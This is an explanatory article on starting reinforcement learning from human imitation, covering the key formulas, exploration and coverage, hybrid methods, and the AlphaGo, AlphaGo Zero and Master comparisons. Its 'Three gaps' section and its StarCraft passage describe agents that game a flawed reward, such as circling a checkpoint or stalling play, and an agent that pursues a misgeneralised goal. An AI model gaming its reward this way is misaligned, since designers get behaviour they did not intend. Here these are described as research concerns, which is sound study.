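# Starting reinforcement learning from human imitation: does it help, and does the agent end up pursuing the true objective?

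## How imitation and reinforcement learning are combined

Many artificial agents learn in two stages. In the first, called imitation learning, a neural network learns to predict what people did in recorded situations, so it roughly copies their behaviour. In the second, called reinforcement learning, the network acts for itself and receives a numerical score, and training then adjusts it to raise that score. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained its Go program AlphaGo this way and described it in a paper in January 2016. The companies behind today's chatbots use the same order, as do many robotics groups. Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, describe this two-stage approach as standard practice from robotics to language.

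Some researchers think reinforcement learning would make no progress in a hard environment without a start from human imitation, while others think that start ties the agent to human habits. Researchers also disagree about whether an agent that first imitates people and then trains to maximize a score ends up pursuing what its designers wanted. These arguments all rely on a few technical ideas, most of which can be expressed in three formulas.

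### A racing agent

Take an agent that learns a kart-racing video game from recordings of people playing it. At every moment the agent faces a *state*, here the picture on the screen, and picks an *action*, such as steering left or braking. Its *policy*, written $\pi(a\mid s)$, is the rule that gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. The policy is usually a neural network, and training changes these probabilities by adjusting the network's internal numbers, called weights. One race from start to finish is an *episode*. The *reward* is a number that the designers assign to what happens, here 1 for winning the race and 0 for anything else. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected reward per episode.

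Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* why this search is hard. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, so it has to try things. The reward may also arrive long after the actions that earned it. In chess, for example, the result comes only at the end, and the training algorithm has to work out which of many moves contributed to it. Imitation has neither problem, because a recording shows what the person did in every frame, and the agent learns to copy that.

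### What each formula does to the probability of an action

The commonest form of imitation learning is *behavioural cloning*. Its product is a clone of the *demonstrators*, the people who made the recordings. Given a dataset $D$ of recorded states and actions, cloning adjusts the weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big].$$

If the network gives probability 0.2 to the action the human took, the loss on that example is about 1.6; at probability 0.8 it is about 0.2. Training reduces this loss, so each step makes the human's action more probable in that state and the alternatives less probable. With enough data, the clone matches the human frequencies. If players braked at a certain bend 70 times in 100, the clone brakes there with probability 0.7. The loss does not depend on whether braking was wise, so actions from a champion's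 best corner are weighted the same as actions from a beginner's crash.

The simplest reinforcement learning update is the *policy gradient*. The agent plays an episode with its current policy, the episode ends with a result $z$, and for each action along the way the weights move by

$$\Delta\theta \propto z\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

The gradient term is the direction that makes action $a$ more probable, which is also the direction cloning takes. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two gradients, and the differences are few. In reinforcement learning, the actions come from the agent's own play, and the episode's result multiplies each step. A positive result raises the probability of every action in the episode, a negative one lowers it, and zero leaves it unchanged. This is crude, because a good overtaking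 move gets no credit if the race is lost, while a blunder gets some if the race is won. Over thousands of episodes these errors average out, because good actions occur more often in wins. But the update never directly reinforces an action that the policy doesn't try.

The third formula joins the two stages. It rewards the agent while charging it for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_0$, usually the policy as it stood when reinforcement learning began:

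$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[r(a)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

The KL divergence measures how far the action probabilities have moved. It is zero when the two policies agree and infinite if the new policy uses an action to which the old one gave no probability. The number $\beta$ sets the price of each unit of movement. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the policy that solves the problem:

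$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof is short. Some rearranging turns the objective into $\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, when the two policies coincide.

The new policy multiplies each action's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's reward. Suppose the clone takes a shortcut 1% of the time and the usual road 99% of the time, and that the shortcut earns a reward of 1 and the road 0. With $\beta=1$, the shortcut's probability rises only to 2.7%. With $\beta=0.2$ it rises to 60%, and with $\beta=0.1$ to 99.6%. If the clone had given the shortcut a probability of exactly zero, that probability would stay at zero for every $\beta$.

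Korbak and colleagues interpret training with the penalty as a Bayesian update, with the starting policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They also point out that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on whichever output scores highest, even if the reward is perfect. That may be fine for a racing agent, but it is a defect in a chatbot, which ought to have more than one way of answering.

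The formula covers a single choice. Over a whole race, the long-run value of the action replaces the immediate reward, as in the derivation in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). Practical algorithms also only approximate the objective, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes of the methods commonly used for language models. Training pushes the agent toward the formula's solution but may not reach it.

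### The pipeline, from AlphaGo to language models

The designers collect demonstrations and train a policy, the clone, to imitate them. They then start reinforcement learning from the clone's weights and decide whether to keep pulling the policy back toward the clone during this training.

In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a 13-layer network for AlphaGo to predict a human player's next move, using 30 million positions from the KGS Go Server, where people play online. On held-out positions, the network picked the human's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system from other groups.

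They then copied the clone's weights into a second network of the same shape and had it play against randomly selected earlier versions of itself, because a policy that practises only against its newest version can overfit to that opponent. The reward was zero until the end of the game, then +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and they updated the network with the plain policy gradient. The new network won more than 80% of its games against the clone. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. The best previous network trained only by imitation had won 11% against Pachi.

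On the last decision, whether to keep pulling, AlphaGo's update had no KL penalty, so nothing held the second network near human play. Yet the clone came back into the finished program by another route. AlphaGo chose its moves by searching through possible continuations, and a policy network's probabilities decided which moves the search tried first. Silver and colleagues found that the clone did this job better than the stronger reinforcement-learned network, presumably, they wrote, because people consider a varied set of promising moves while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. For judging who was winning, the preference went the other way: estimates that came from the reinforcement-learned player's games worked better. The program that beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to nil thus used imitation to propose moves and reinforcement learning to evaluate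 them. (Its successor AlphaGo Zero did without the human games.)

Language models follow the same outline. The prompt is the state, the reply is the action, and an episode is usually one prompt and one reply. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, whose methods it later used for ChatGPT. OpenAI first trained the model to imitate roughly 10,000 examples of good answers, mostly written by people, a step called *supervised fine-tuning*. It then trained a separate reward model on people's comparisons between answers. Finally, it used reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts to raise the reward model's scores.

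Training a language model differs from training a Go program in several ways. A language model first learns to imitate an enormous body of text and then a set of chosen examples, so its imitation stage is two stages. Designers also commonly keep the KL penalty because, as Lambert explains, a policy that starts with many abilities should not drift too far from them in pursuit of reward. The demonstrations can also come from other models instead of people. The open model Tülu 3 learned from about a million examples that came largely from other models, including GPT-4o.

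### Why designers do not stop at the clone

Skilled players rarely end up on the grass facing backwards, so their recordings contain few images of that situation. If a clone takes one bend slightly too wide, it receives an image slightly unlike any in its training data. Its next action is then a little worse, which makes the next image even less like the training data, and this *compounding error* soon takes the clone somewhere no demonstrator went.

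*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how much a clone's mistakes can compound. If the clone errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step on the states that the demonstrator visits, and its mistakes don't affect later steps, it makes $T\epsilon$ mistakes on average in a task of $T$ steps. But a first mistake can spoil every step after it, so the expected total can grow like $T^2\epsilon$. For an error rate of one in 10,000 and a race of 1,000 steps, $T\epsilon$ is a tenth of a mistake, while the $T^2\epsilon$ bound is 100.

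Their remedy, DAgger, runs the learner, asks the expert what to do in the states the learner reached, adds those answers to the dataset, and retrains. It works best where a single mistake is easy to recover from, and it needs an expert who is available throughout training. Some roboticists instead have the policy commit to several actions at a time, so that it makes fewer decisions that could go wrong. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes compounding error as a common motive for doing this.

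Later theory suggests that the quadratic growth is not universal. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that cloning with the logarithmic loss above needs data that grows only linearly with the length of the task, provided that the expert always acts the same way in the same state, the network can represent the expert, and the same weights are used at every time step. They also show that consulting the expert interactively brings no general improvement under those conditions. In their tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer episodes did not make the clone worse relative to its expert. By contrast, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that when actions are continuous quantities, such as a steering angle, the error can grow exponentially with task length even when the physical system is stable. How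 much errors compound depends a good deal on the task and on how the network generalises to states it has not seen.

Reinforcement learning addresses the cause of the problem, because the agent trains on the states it reaches by itself. A kart that keeps landing on the grass, for example, gets practice at leaving it. But practice cannot teach an agent to recover from states where recovery is impossible, which Swamy (2026) illustrates in *Efficient Interactive Learning* with a walk along the edge of a cliff.

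Cloning's other shortfall, which would remain even if the clone never made an error, is that training doesn't push the clone to do better than the demonstrators. Its loss is lowest when it behaves exactly as they did. A clone of many players can beat a typical one of them if it always takes the most common action, because this filters out individual mistakes. Any further improvement would be surprising, and designers who want it have to add a reward.

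### Coverage and pass@k

In return, the clone gives reinforcement learning a starting point for exploration. Swamy imagines an agent that makes a series of left-or-right decisions, each of which doubles the number of possible outcomes. After 50 decisions there are about a thousand trillion outcomes, only one of which is rewarded, and an agent that chooses at random will in practice never find it. A clone that gets each decision right with probability 0.9 finds it about once in 200 attempts, and the policy gradient can then make those successes more frequent.

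*Coverage* is how much probability the starting policy gives to the actions a good policy needs. Wagenmaker and colleagues define a version relative to the demonstrator: a policy has coverage $\gamma$ if, in every state, it gives each action at least $\gamma$ times the probability that the demonstrator gives it. At $\gamma=0.1$, the agent may need ten times as many tries as the demonstrator to produce some useful action. They also prove that cloning can fail to provide this coverage. Suppose skilled players use a hidden ramp in one race out of 200, and the dataset holds 100 races. There is about a 61% chance that no recording shows the ramp. A clone that matches the observed frequencies would then never take it, so reinforcement learning on the clone's own attempts could not teach it that the ramp helps. Neural networks seldom output an exact zero, but a probability of one in a billion has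 nearly the same effect. This definition applies only to actions that demonstrators take, and the recordings may not help with coverage of moves that no human would play.

Since nobody can list the needed actions for most tasks, researchers often measure success over repeated attempts instead. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$,

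$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

For the clone in the 50-decision example, pass@1 is about 0.5% and pass@200 is about 64%. A small $k$ shows what the policy usually does, while a large $k$ shows what it can do given many attempts, and therefore what reinforcement learning has a realistic chance of finding and reinforcing.

### Three gaps

Coverage concerns whether the agent can find the reward. Three gaps determine whether finding it gives the designers what they want, and people who discuss this method often conflate them.

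Human demonstrators may not do what earns the most points. The people in the recordings, for example, may have been driving for fun or trying out a new kart. Reinforcement learning is meant to close the gap between copying people and maximizing reward. Silver and colleagues describe their second stage this way, as moving the policy from predicting human moves toward winning games.

In Go, the reward is nearly identical to the *true objective*, meaning what the designers actually want, because they want the agent to win and the rules decide who won. In other tasks the two can differ widely. A designer who rewards the kart for each checkpoint it passes, hoping for fast laps, may get a kart that circles one checkpoint. For chatbots, Lambert calls the reward model "at best a proxy objective", and even what it should match is unclear, since human raters in two well-known projects cited by Korbak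 and colleagues agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time. More reinforcement learning does not narrow the gap between the reward and the true objective, and optimizing hard for a flawed reward can worsen performance on the true objective.

Finally, the trained agent may pursue something other than what the reward measures. The reward enters training only as the multiplier $z$ in the update, and this does not by itself make the reward the network's goal. Suppose that on every training track a red banner hangs over the finish line. A policy that steers for the finish and a policy that steers for red banners earn identical rewards, so the updates don't favor either. On a new track with a red banner over the car park, the policy that steers for banners drives quickly and skilfully to the car park, even if the training reward captured the true objective perfectly.

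Starting from human imitation affects this through the KL-penalised solution. When two actions earn the same reward, the exponential factors cancel and $\pi^*(a)/\pi^*(b)=\pi_0(a)/\pi_0(b)$, so the agent keeps the clone's relative preference between them. If people ram other karts in 1% of races, and ramming wins exactly as often as clean driving, the ideal penalised agent still rams in 1% of races, even though the reward contains no rule against ramming. This protection is weak, because if ramming always wins and clean driving wins 90% of the time, the share of ramming rises to 2.7% at $\beta=0.1$ and to 99.6% at $\beta=0.01$. The same effect also preserves bad habits, so an agent that starts from recordings of people who ram constantly will keep doing so when the rewards are equal.

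## The case for starting from human behaviour

People who favour starting from human behaviour see exploration as the main obstacle in hard environments. The policy gradient directly reinforces only actions that the agent tries, so an agent that begins with random weights may never earn a reward to learn from.

Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, make the argument with an Atari game that researchers often use to test exploration. In the first room the player has to climb down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, jump over a skull, and climb up a third ladder to reach a key. The game gives no points before the key. The chance of reaching it is the product of the chances of completing each of these five stages, so random button presses earn a reward only about once in half a million steps.

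Robots face the same difficulty. *Efficiently Initializing Reinforcement Learning With Prior Policies* (Uchendu and Xiao, 2022) describes a simulated hand that earns a reward only once a door is completely open, so grasping the handle earns nothing. The accompanying paper, *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022), says that often "the most difficult part of this process is the very beginning".

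### Twenty steps, ten actions

Suppose a task has 20 steps with 10 possible actions at each, and only one sequence earns a reward. A random policy finds that sequence on average once in $10^{20}$ episodes. At a million simulated episodes per second, the first success would take about three million years.

| Chance of the right action at each step | Success over 20 steps | Success over 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
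| 10% (random) | 1 in $10^{20}$ | 1 in $10^{40}$ |
| 50% | about 1 in a million | about 1 in a trillion |
| 90% | 12% | 1.5% |
| 90%, but zero at one step | never | never |

A clone that is right 90% of the time at each step succeeds in about one episode in eight, which gives the policy gradient plenty of successful episodes to reinforce. At 50% per step, a fast simulator could still run enough episodes to produce an occasional success, but a physical robot could not. The last row applies to the racing agent whose recordings never showed the hidden ramp.

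The 90% clone is nine times as likely as the random policy to get each step right, so it is $9^T$ times as likely to get all $T$ steps right. But its own success rate also shrinks exponentially with $T$, only more slowly. Over 200 steps, it succeeds about once in 1.4 billion episodes. Starting from a clone therefore lets reinforcement learning manage longer tasks, but avoiding this exponential decline requires using the demonstrations differently.

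### Learning the last step first

Salimans and Chen place the agent near the end of a recorded human game, in front of the key, where a single jump earns the reward. Once the agent does this reliably, they move the starting point back to the ladder, then to the skull, and so on to the beginning. The agent has only a little to discover at each stage because it can already play the rest. In the 20-step task, this takes about ten tries per step, or 200 in all. More generally, they find that the running time grows with the square of the number of steps instead of exponentially.

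The researchers recorded one demonstration of Montezuma's Revenge that scored 71,500 points, using a tool that let them rewind their mistakes. The trained agent scored 74,500 by picking up extra diamonds and using a key that reappears after a while, which the researchers hadn't known about. The agent never trained to copy the human's actions, so the recording helped mainly by supplying places to start from. Training still took two weeks on 128 graphics processors, and the average score fell to 10,000 when the researchers made the game repeat the previous action a quarter of the time. The method also worked much less well on two other Atari games, Gravitar and Pitfall.

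An agent can easily be reset to any chosen moment in a game, but not in a real kitchen. Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning gets the agent to useful states without such resets. An existing policy, the *guide*, controls the first part of each episode, and the learner controls the rest. As the learner improves, it takes over earlier, until it controls whole episodes. The guide can be a clone, a hand-written program or anything else that picks actions.

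In the 20-step task, a guide that chooses correctly 90% of the time at each step reaches the last step in 13.5% of episodes. A learner that tries the ten actions there at random needs about 74 episodes on average to find the right one. The learner then takes over one step earlier. If it keeps each action it finds, all 20 stages take about 650 episodes.

Uchendu and colleagues back the method with two theorems. The first, which they adapt from work in 1993, concerns a task like this one with two actions per step. An agent that explores at random until it sees a reward needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the number of steps $H$. The second theorem assumes that the guide visits every state on the best policy's path at least $1/C$ times as often as the best policy does. After $n$ episodes, a simplified version of the method then falls short of the best possible reward by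 at most an amount of order

$$\frac{C\,H^{5/2}\,S^{1/2}\,A}{n^{1/2}},$$

where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. If $C$ and $S$ stay fixed, a task twice as long needs 32 times as many episodes. For random search in the 20-step task, doubling the length multiplies the number by $10^{20}$.

However, $C$ can grow exponentially with task length. It does so for both the 90% guide and a 50% guide, reaching about 7.4 and 524,288 respectively in the 20-step task. The bound is polynomial only when the guide keeps reaching the right places as tasks get longer, which is more plausible where it can recover from mistakes.

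The assumption is also lenient because it concerns only which states the guide reaches, not which actions it takes there. A guide that never picks the right final action does no harm, since the learner tries all ten actions. But if the guide never picks the right twelfth action, it never reaches the thirteenth step, and $C$ is infinite. A bad enough guide can even make learning slower than random exploration. Uchendu and colleagues give the example of a guide trained to stand still in a small maze.

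The experiments suggest that the method needs few demonstrations. A simulated robot arm earned a reward only when it lifted an object. With 20 demonstrations, a clone succeeded 19% of the time, and a standard reinforcement learning method with the demonstrations in its memory never succeeded. Adding a guide raised the standard method's success rate to 91%. With 2,000 demonstrations, the standard method reached 92% without a guide, and with 20,000 the clone alone did as well, by which point exploration was no longer the problem.

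### Random exploration is not the only alternative

The exponential lower bound applies to agents that explore at random. Uchendu and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that seeks out unfamiliar states can succeed in polynomially many episodes without a guide, although it has to estimate its own uncertainty, which is hard for a neural network that works from images.

*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) cites a bound for one such algorithm, R-MAX. In an environment without randomness, R-MAX needs at most as many steps as the number of states times the number of actions times the length of the task. If the 20-step task has one "on track" state and one "off track" state per step, the bound is about 8,000 steps, or 400 episodes, compared with 650 episodes with a 90% guide.

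But this calculation assumes that the agent can recognise when it has reached a new state. If every sequence of actions leads to a different state, reaching a new one doesn't help the agent find the right sequence. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that in the worst case any algorithm must then try about half of all the sequences to have an even chance of success. A demonstration would still help, because it shows the right sequence. So the argument for human data is strongest where the agent can't tell from the environment whether it is making progress.

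### Mixing demonstrations with the agent's own experience

Many reinforcement learning methods also learn a *value function*, an estimate of how much reward will follow from each action. Uchendu and Xiao found that starting such a method from a pretrained policy often works badly. The value function starts out random, so updates based on it undo what the policy learned in pretraining. *Hybrid* methods avoid this by training on recorded data and the agent's own experience together.

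Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, used recordings of human play to start reinforcement learning on 42 Atari games. A person played each game between three and twelve times. The network first trained on these recordings alone, with one loss that fitted its value estimates to the rewards and another that pushed the value of the human's action above the rest. The second loss matters because the recordings don't show the results of actions the person never took, so the network could otherwise give those actions absurdly high values. The agent then played the games itself and kept the human data in its memory permanently.

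During the first million steps, this agent did better than a comparable one without demonstrations in 41 of the 42 games. The other agent needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. The agent with demonstrations also beat the best human recording in 14 games and the best published reinforcement learning scores in 11, whereas pure imitation fell short of the demonstrator in every game. In the hardest exploration games, such as Pitfall and Montezuma's Revenge, the training algorithm used a growing share of human data as training went on. In most other games, that share levelled off.

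*Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning* (2023) lists six empirical works in which mixing recorded data with fresh experience outperformed using either alone. *Hybrid RL* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) offers a theoretical reason. Its algorithm repeatedly fits a value function to both kinds of data, then takes the action with the highest estimated value. If the value function is accurate on both the recorded data and the states the agent reaches, the agent does at least as well as any policy that the recordings cover. If it is inaccurate on the states the agent reaches, those states must be unfamiliar, and the new data collected there corrects it. The agent therefore needs no separate exploration strategy.

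The proof requires an environment with a suitably simple mathematical structure, a family of value functions rich enough to represent every intermediate estimate, and recordings that cover a good policy, though some of the recordings can be bad. On Montezuma's Revenge, Song and colleagues' hybrid method used 100,000 recorded transitions and learned nearly ten times faster than a method designed for exploring that game. When half the transitions came from a random policy, behavioural cloning failed completely, but the hybrid still learned.

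Other theorems find smaller benefits. *Policy Finetuning* (2021) considers an existing policy that already covers the good actions well. The best algorithm then either relies on data from that policy or explores without it, and mixing the two brings an advantage only under weaker assumptions. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) analyses a clone followed by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Write $V$ for a policy's expected reward, $\pi_E$ for the demonstrator and $\pi_0$ for the clone, and suppose that training comes within $\delta$ of the best penalised score. The demonstrator's policy is one of the candidates, so

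$$V(\pi_{\text{trained}}) \ge V(\pi_E) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_E\,\|\,\pi_0) - \delta,$$

with the KL divergence added up over the episode. More demonstrations bring the clone closer to the demonstrator. The designers can then afford a larger $\beta$, which makes the learning problem easier. With near-optimal demonstrations, the bound on the number of episodes falls in proportion to how many there are, so ten times the demonstrations means a tenth of the episodes. But the algorithms in this analysis explore systematically and would need only polynomially many episodes even without demonstrations. For them, human data is a discount on a feasible task.

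### From StarCraft to alignment

In StarCraft II, a war game in which players gather resources and build armies, reinforcement learning seemed to need human demonstrations for more than faster training. A player chooses among roughly 100 million possible actions at each of thousands of moments. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017, *StarCraft II*) trained agents from scratch against the game's easiest built-in opponent, and none won a game. The most successful agent trained on wins and losses learned to lift its buildings out of reach until time ran out. More frequent rewards, the obvious alternative to demonstrations, didn't solve the problem either. When agents were rewarded with the game's running score, most simply left their first workers mining and built nothing. Vinyals and colleagues proposed using recorded human games to "bootstrap or complement reinforcement learning". DeepMind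 later did this with AlphaStar, and OpenAI's Video PreTraining used a similar approach in Minecraft.

Unlike StarCraft, running a business has no rules that decide who won. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) addressed such tasks in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They mainly proposed learning a reward from users' feedback, but they called imitation a strong alternative. They reasoned that an agent that copies well-intentioned people closely enough should behave as its users intend.

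Leike and colleagues attached four caveats. Demonstrations have to come from experts, while non-experts can often give feedback. Much of the thinking behind an expert's actions doesn't show in the actions. Learned behaviour may carry over to new situations less well than a learned reward would. And imitation alone rarely outperforms people. They therefore doubted that imitation would stay competitive, but thought it could serve as a "stepping stone", with imitation-trained agents working as research assistants on the alignment of later systems. This argument supports imitation by itself and leaves open whether the good behaviour would persist through reinforcement learning.

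### Where the benefit should disappear

If the exploration argument is right, human data should help more as tasks get longer and rewards rarer, and should help little where random behaviour already finds the reward. Laidlaw and colleagues provide a way to check the second prediction. They collected 155 game environments without randomness and trained agents in them from scratch with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 of the environments within five million steps.

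In 104 of the environments, an agent could play optimally by always taking the action that gives the best average result when all later actions are random. PPO solved 77% of these environments and 29% of the others. This rule is useless in practice in the 20-step task, because even after a correct first action, random play succeeds only once in $10^{19}$ attempts. Laidlaw and colleagues used this idea to measure difficulty as roughly the number of steps an agent must plan ahead before random play reveals the best action. Their measure also predicted how starting from a policy trained on human data would affect learning.

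Human data isn't always needed when rewards are rare, though. *Go-Explore* (2019) reports an exploration method that solved the first level of Montezuma's Revenge using only shrunken images of the screen and no game-specific knowledge. Successful runs took about 11 hours on average on a single 22-processor machine. The exploration used a version of the game without randomness, so the researchers then trained policies to cope with variation, using the discovered trajectories as demonstrations. This training succeeded in 40% of attempts with one demonstration and in all five attempts with ten.

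## The case for starting from scratch

Go-Explore needed no human demonstrations because it generated its own. DeepMind had already done something similar in Go with AlphaGo Zero, which it presented in October 2017. The program started from random weights, trained on no human games, and became stronger than every earlier version of AlphaGo. In DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) attributed this strength to the program being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". On this view, human data is unnecessary wherever an agent can generate its own experience, and starting from it can leave the agent permanently worse off.

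### The ceiling argument

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, make the argument for AI in general. They accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level. But existing data does not contain new theorems or technologies, and they expect that developers will soon run out of human data good enough to improve a strong model. A fixed method of generating synthetic data would only postpone the problem, because an improving agent outgrows it, whereas the agent's own experience can keep improving as the agent does.

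They also argue that imitation passes on human mistakes. An agent trained on the human reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on the reasoning of 300 years ago might have used Newtonian mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by testing it against the world, which an agent that only copies their thoughts can't do.

Human ratings can also limit how well an agent performs. If an expert scores an agent's proposals before anyone tries them, the agent gets no reward for a good strategy that the expert underrates. Silver and Sutton prefer *grounded* rewards, which are based on measured outcomes, such as a student's exam results or the strength of a new material.

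The point about ratings is a reason to change the reward, but designers can do that and still use demonstrations, as DeepMind did with the first AlphaGo. A limit on pure imitation also doesn't imply a limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve afterwards. The limit would persist only if starting from human demonstrations hindered later learning, for example because the agent tried the best actions too rarely or got stuck on a decent strategy that no small change improves. Whether this happens is an empirical question, and the best-known evidence comes from DeepMind's Go programs.

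### How AlphaGo Zero learned

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, gave AlphaGo Zero one network with two outputs. For any position $s$, the network produces a probability $P(s,a)$ for each move $a$ and an estimate $v$, between −1 and 1, of who will win. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. At every step, a simulation picks the move with the highest value of

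$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

Here $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the simulations have tried the move, $Q(s,a)$ is the average estimate of the positions they reached through it, and $c$ sets how much to explore. The second term is larger for moves that the network rates as likely and the search has hardly tried. It shrinks as visits add up, so the search starts with the moves the network rates most likely and ends up concentrating on those that turned out well. The share of visits that each move receives, $\pi(a)$, is usually a better policy than the network's probabilities.

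Training then adjusts the network to minimise

$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\log P(s,a),$$

plus a small penalty on large weights, where $z$ is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not. The first term trains the network to judge positions. The second is the behavioural cloning loss, except that the demonstrator is the program's own search. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 5%, but simulations through that move go well and it collects 1,200 of the 1,600 visits. Its target is then 75%. Training raises its probability, and the next search starts from a better guess. AlphaGo Zero is therefore always imitating a player somewhat stronger than itself, and this demonstrator improves whenever the network does.

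The exploration problem also largely disappears. Random play almost never earns a reward in Montezuma's Revenge, but when a random Go player plays itself, one side wins every game, so there is a training signal from the start. The program also replaces a quarter of the probability at the root of each search with random noise. This gives every legal move some chance of being explored, including good moves to which the network assigns very low probability, without any human examples.

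### What the 100–0 result measured

The first AlphaGo Zero had 20 residual blocks, which are groups of layers with a shortcut connection around each group. It trained for three days on 4.9 million games against itself. After 36 hours it outperformed AlphaGo Lee, the version that had trained for several months and beaten the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 under the time limits of the Lee Sedol match, using 4 of Google's specialised chips while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

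However, AlphaGo Lee also had an older network design. Silver and colleagues measured how much this mattered by training four designs on the same self-play games. Residual layers added over 600 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, and merging the separate policy and value networks added around 600 more. Together that is a lead of about 1,200 points, which means winning about 99.9% of games. So the new design could explain a score close to 100–0 even if both programs had learned from the same games.

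Another comparison in the paper does hold the design fixed. The researchers trained an identical 20-block network to predict human moves from the KGS server. This network started out much stronger than the self-play network, which at first moved at random. It was also the better predictor of professionals' moves, picking the right one 54.3% of the time against 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero after three days. Yet AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first 24 hours of training. (The paper's main text also credits the imitation network with better predictions of who won professional games, but the published errors are 0.207 for that network and 0.177 for AlphaGo Zero, where lower is better.)

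The comparison between AlphaGo Zero and a network trained to imitate human players is good evidence that reinforcement learning can go well beyond imitation in Go. It doesn't test imitation followed by reinforcement learning, because the imitation network received no reinforcement learning. It does suggest that starting from imitation might have saved little time. If a program that began from the imitation network had improved as fast as AlphaGo Zero did from the same strength, it would have finished less than a day earlier.

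### AlphaGo Master

The closest thing to a direct test is a comparison with AlphaGo Master, which used the same architecture, learning algorithm and search as AlphaGo Zero but started from supervised learning on human games. In January 2017 Master beat the strongest professionals 60–0 online. DeepMind then trained a larger AlphaGo Zero for about 40 days, on 29 million games against itself, and it beat Master by 89 games to 11. In a separate tournament with five seconds per move, AlphaGo Zero's rating was 5,185 and Master's was 4,858. A gap of 327 points corresponds to an expected win rate of about 87% for the stronger program, close to the 89% AlphaGo Zero achieved against Master.

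| | AlphaGo Lee | AlphaGo Master | AlphaGo Zero, larger version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Human games | Human games | Random weights |
| Network | Separate policy and value networks, 12 layers each | Combined residual network, size unpublished | Combined residual network, 40 blocks |
| Handcrafted features | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rollouts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training time | Several months | Unpublished | About 40 days |
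| Elo rating | 3,739 | 4,858 | 5,185 |

Master differed from its opponent in more than its starting point, so the match is not strong evidence that human data held Master back. Master also used *rollouts*, fast games played to the end to estimate who is ahead, which could have made its judgements worse if the quick moves were poor. And it received handcrafted descriptions of the board along with the positions of the stones.

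Such features may well have helped. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes KataGo, a program that starts from random weights and uses no human games but has a built-in detector for *ladders*, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board. With this and several other changes, KataGo reached roughly the level of a strong professional at least five times faster than Leela Zero, a public re-creation of AlphaGo Zero. We can't tell from this result how much the ladder detector contributed. But designers can give a program knowledge of Go without starting it from human play, as KataGo shows, whereas Master had both the built-in knowledge and the human start.

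Size and training time could matter even more. Silver and colleagues don't report either for Master. "The same architecture" might mean 20 blocks or 40, and the smaller AlphaGo Zero trained for only three days. In a Reddit question session with David Silver in October 2017, a reader estimated that the larger AlphaGo Zero overtook Master at about day 23. If that is right, AlphaGo Zero gained roughly its whole Elo lead over Master in the last 17 days of training. With longer training, Master might have closed some of that gap, or it might have levelled off.

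It is also uncertain how directly Master learned from people. Andy Okun, reporting on a talk that Silver gave in May 2017, wrote that DeepMind had trained both of Master's networks on games that its predecessors played against themselves. The paper says Master started from human data, which is hard to fully reconcile with Okun's account unless the human influence came mainly through those predecessors. In that case, the match compared AlphaGo Zero with a program already somewhat removed from imitating humans.

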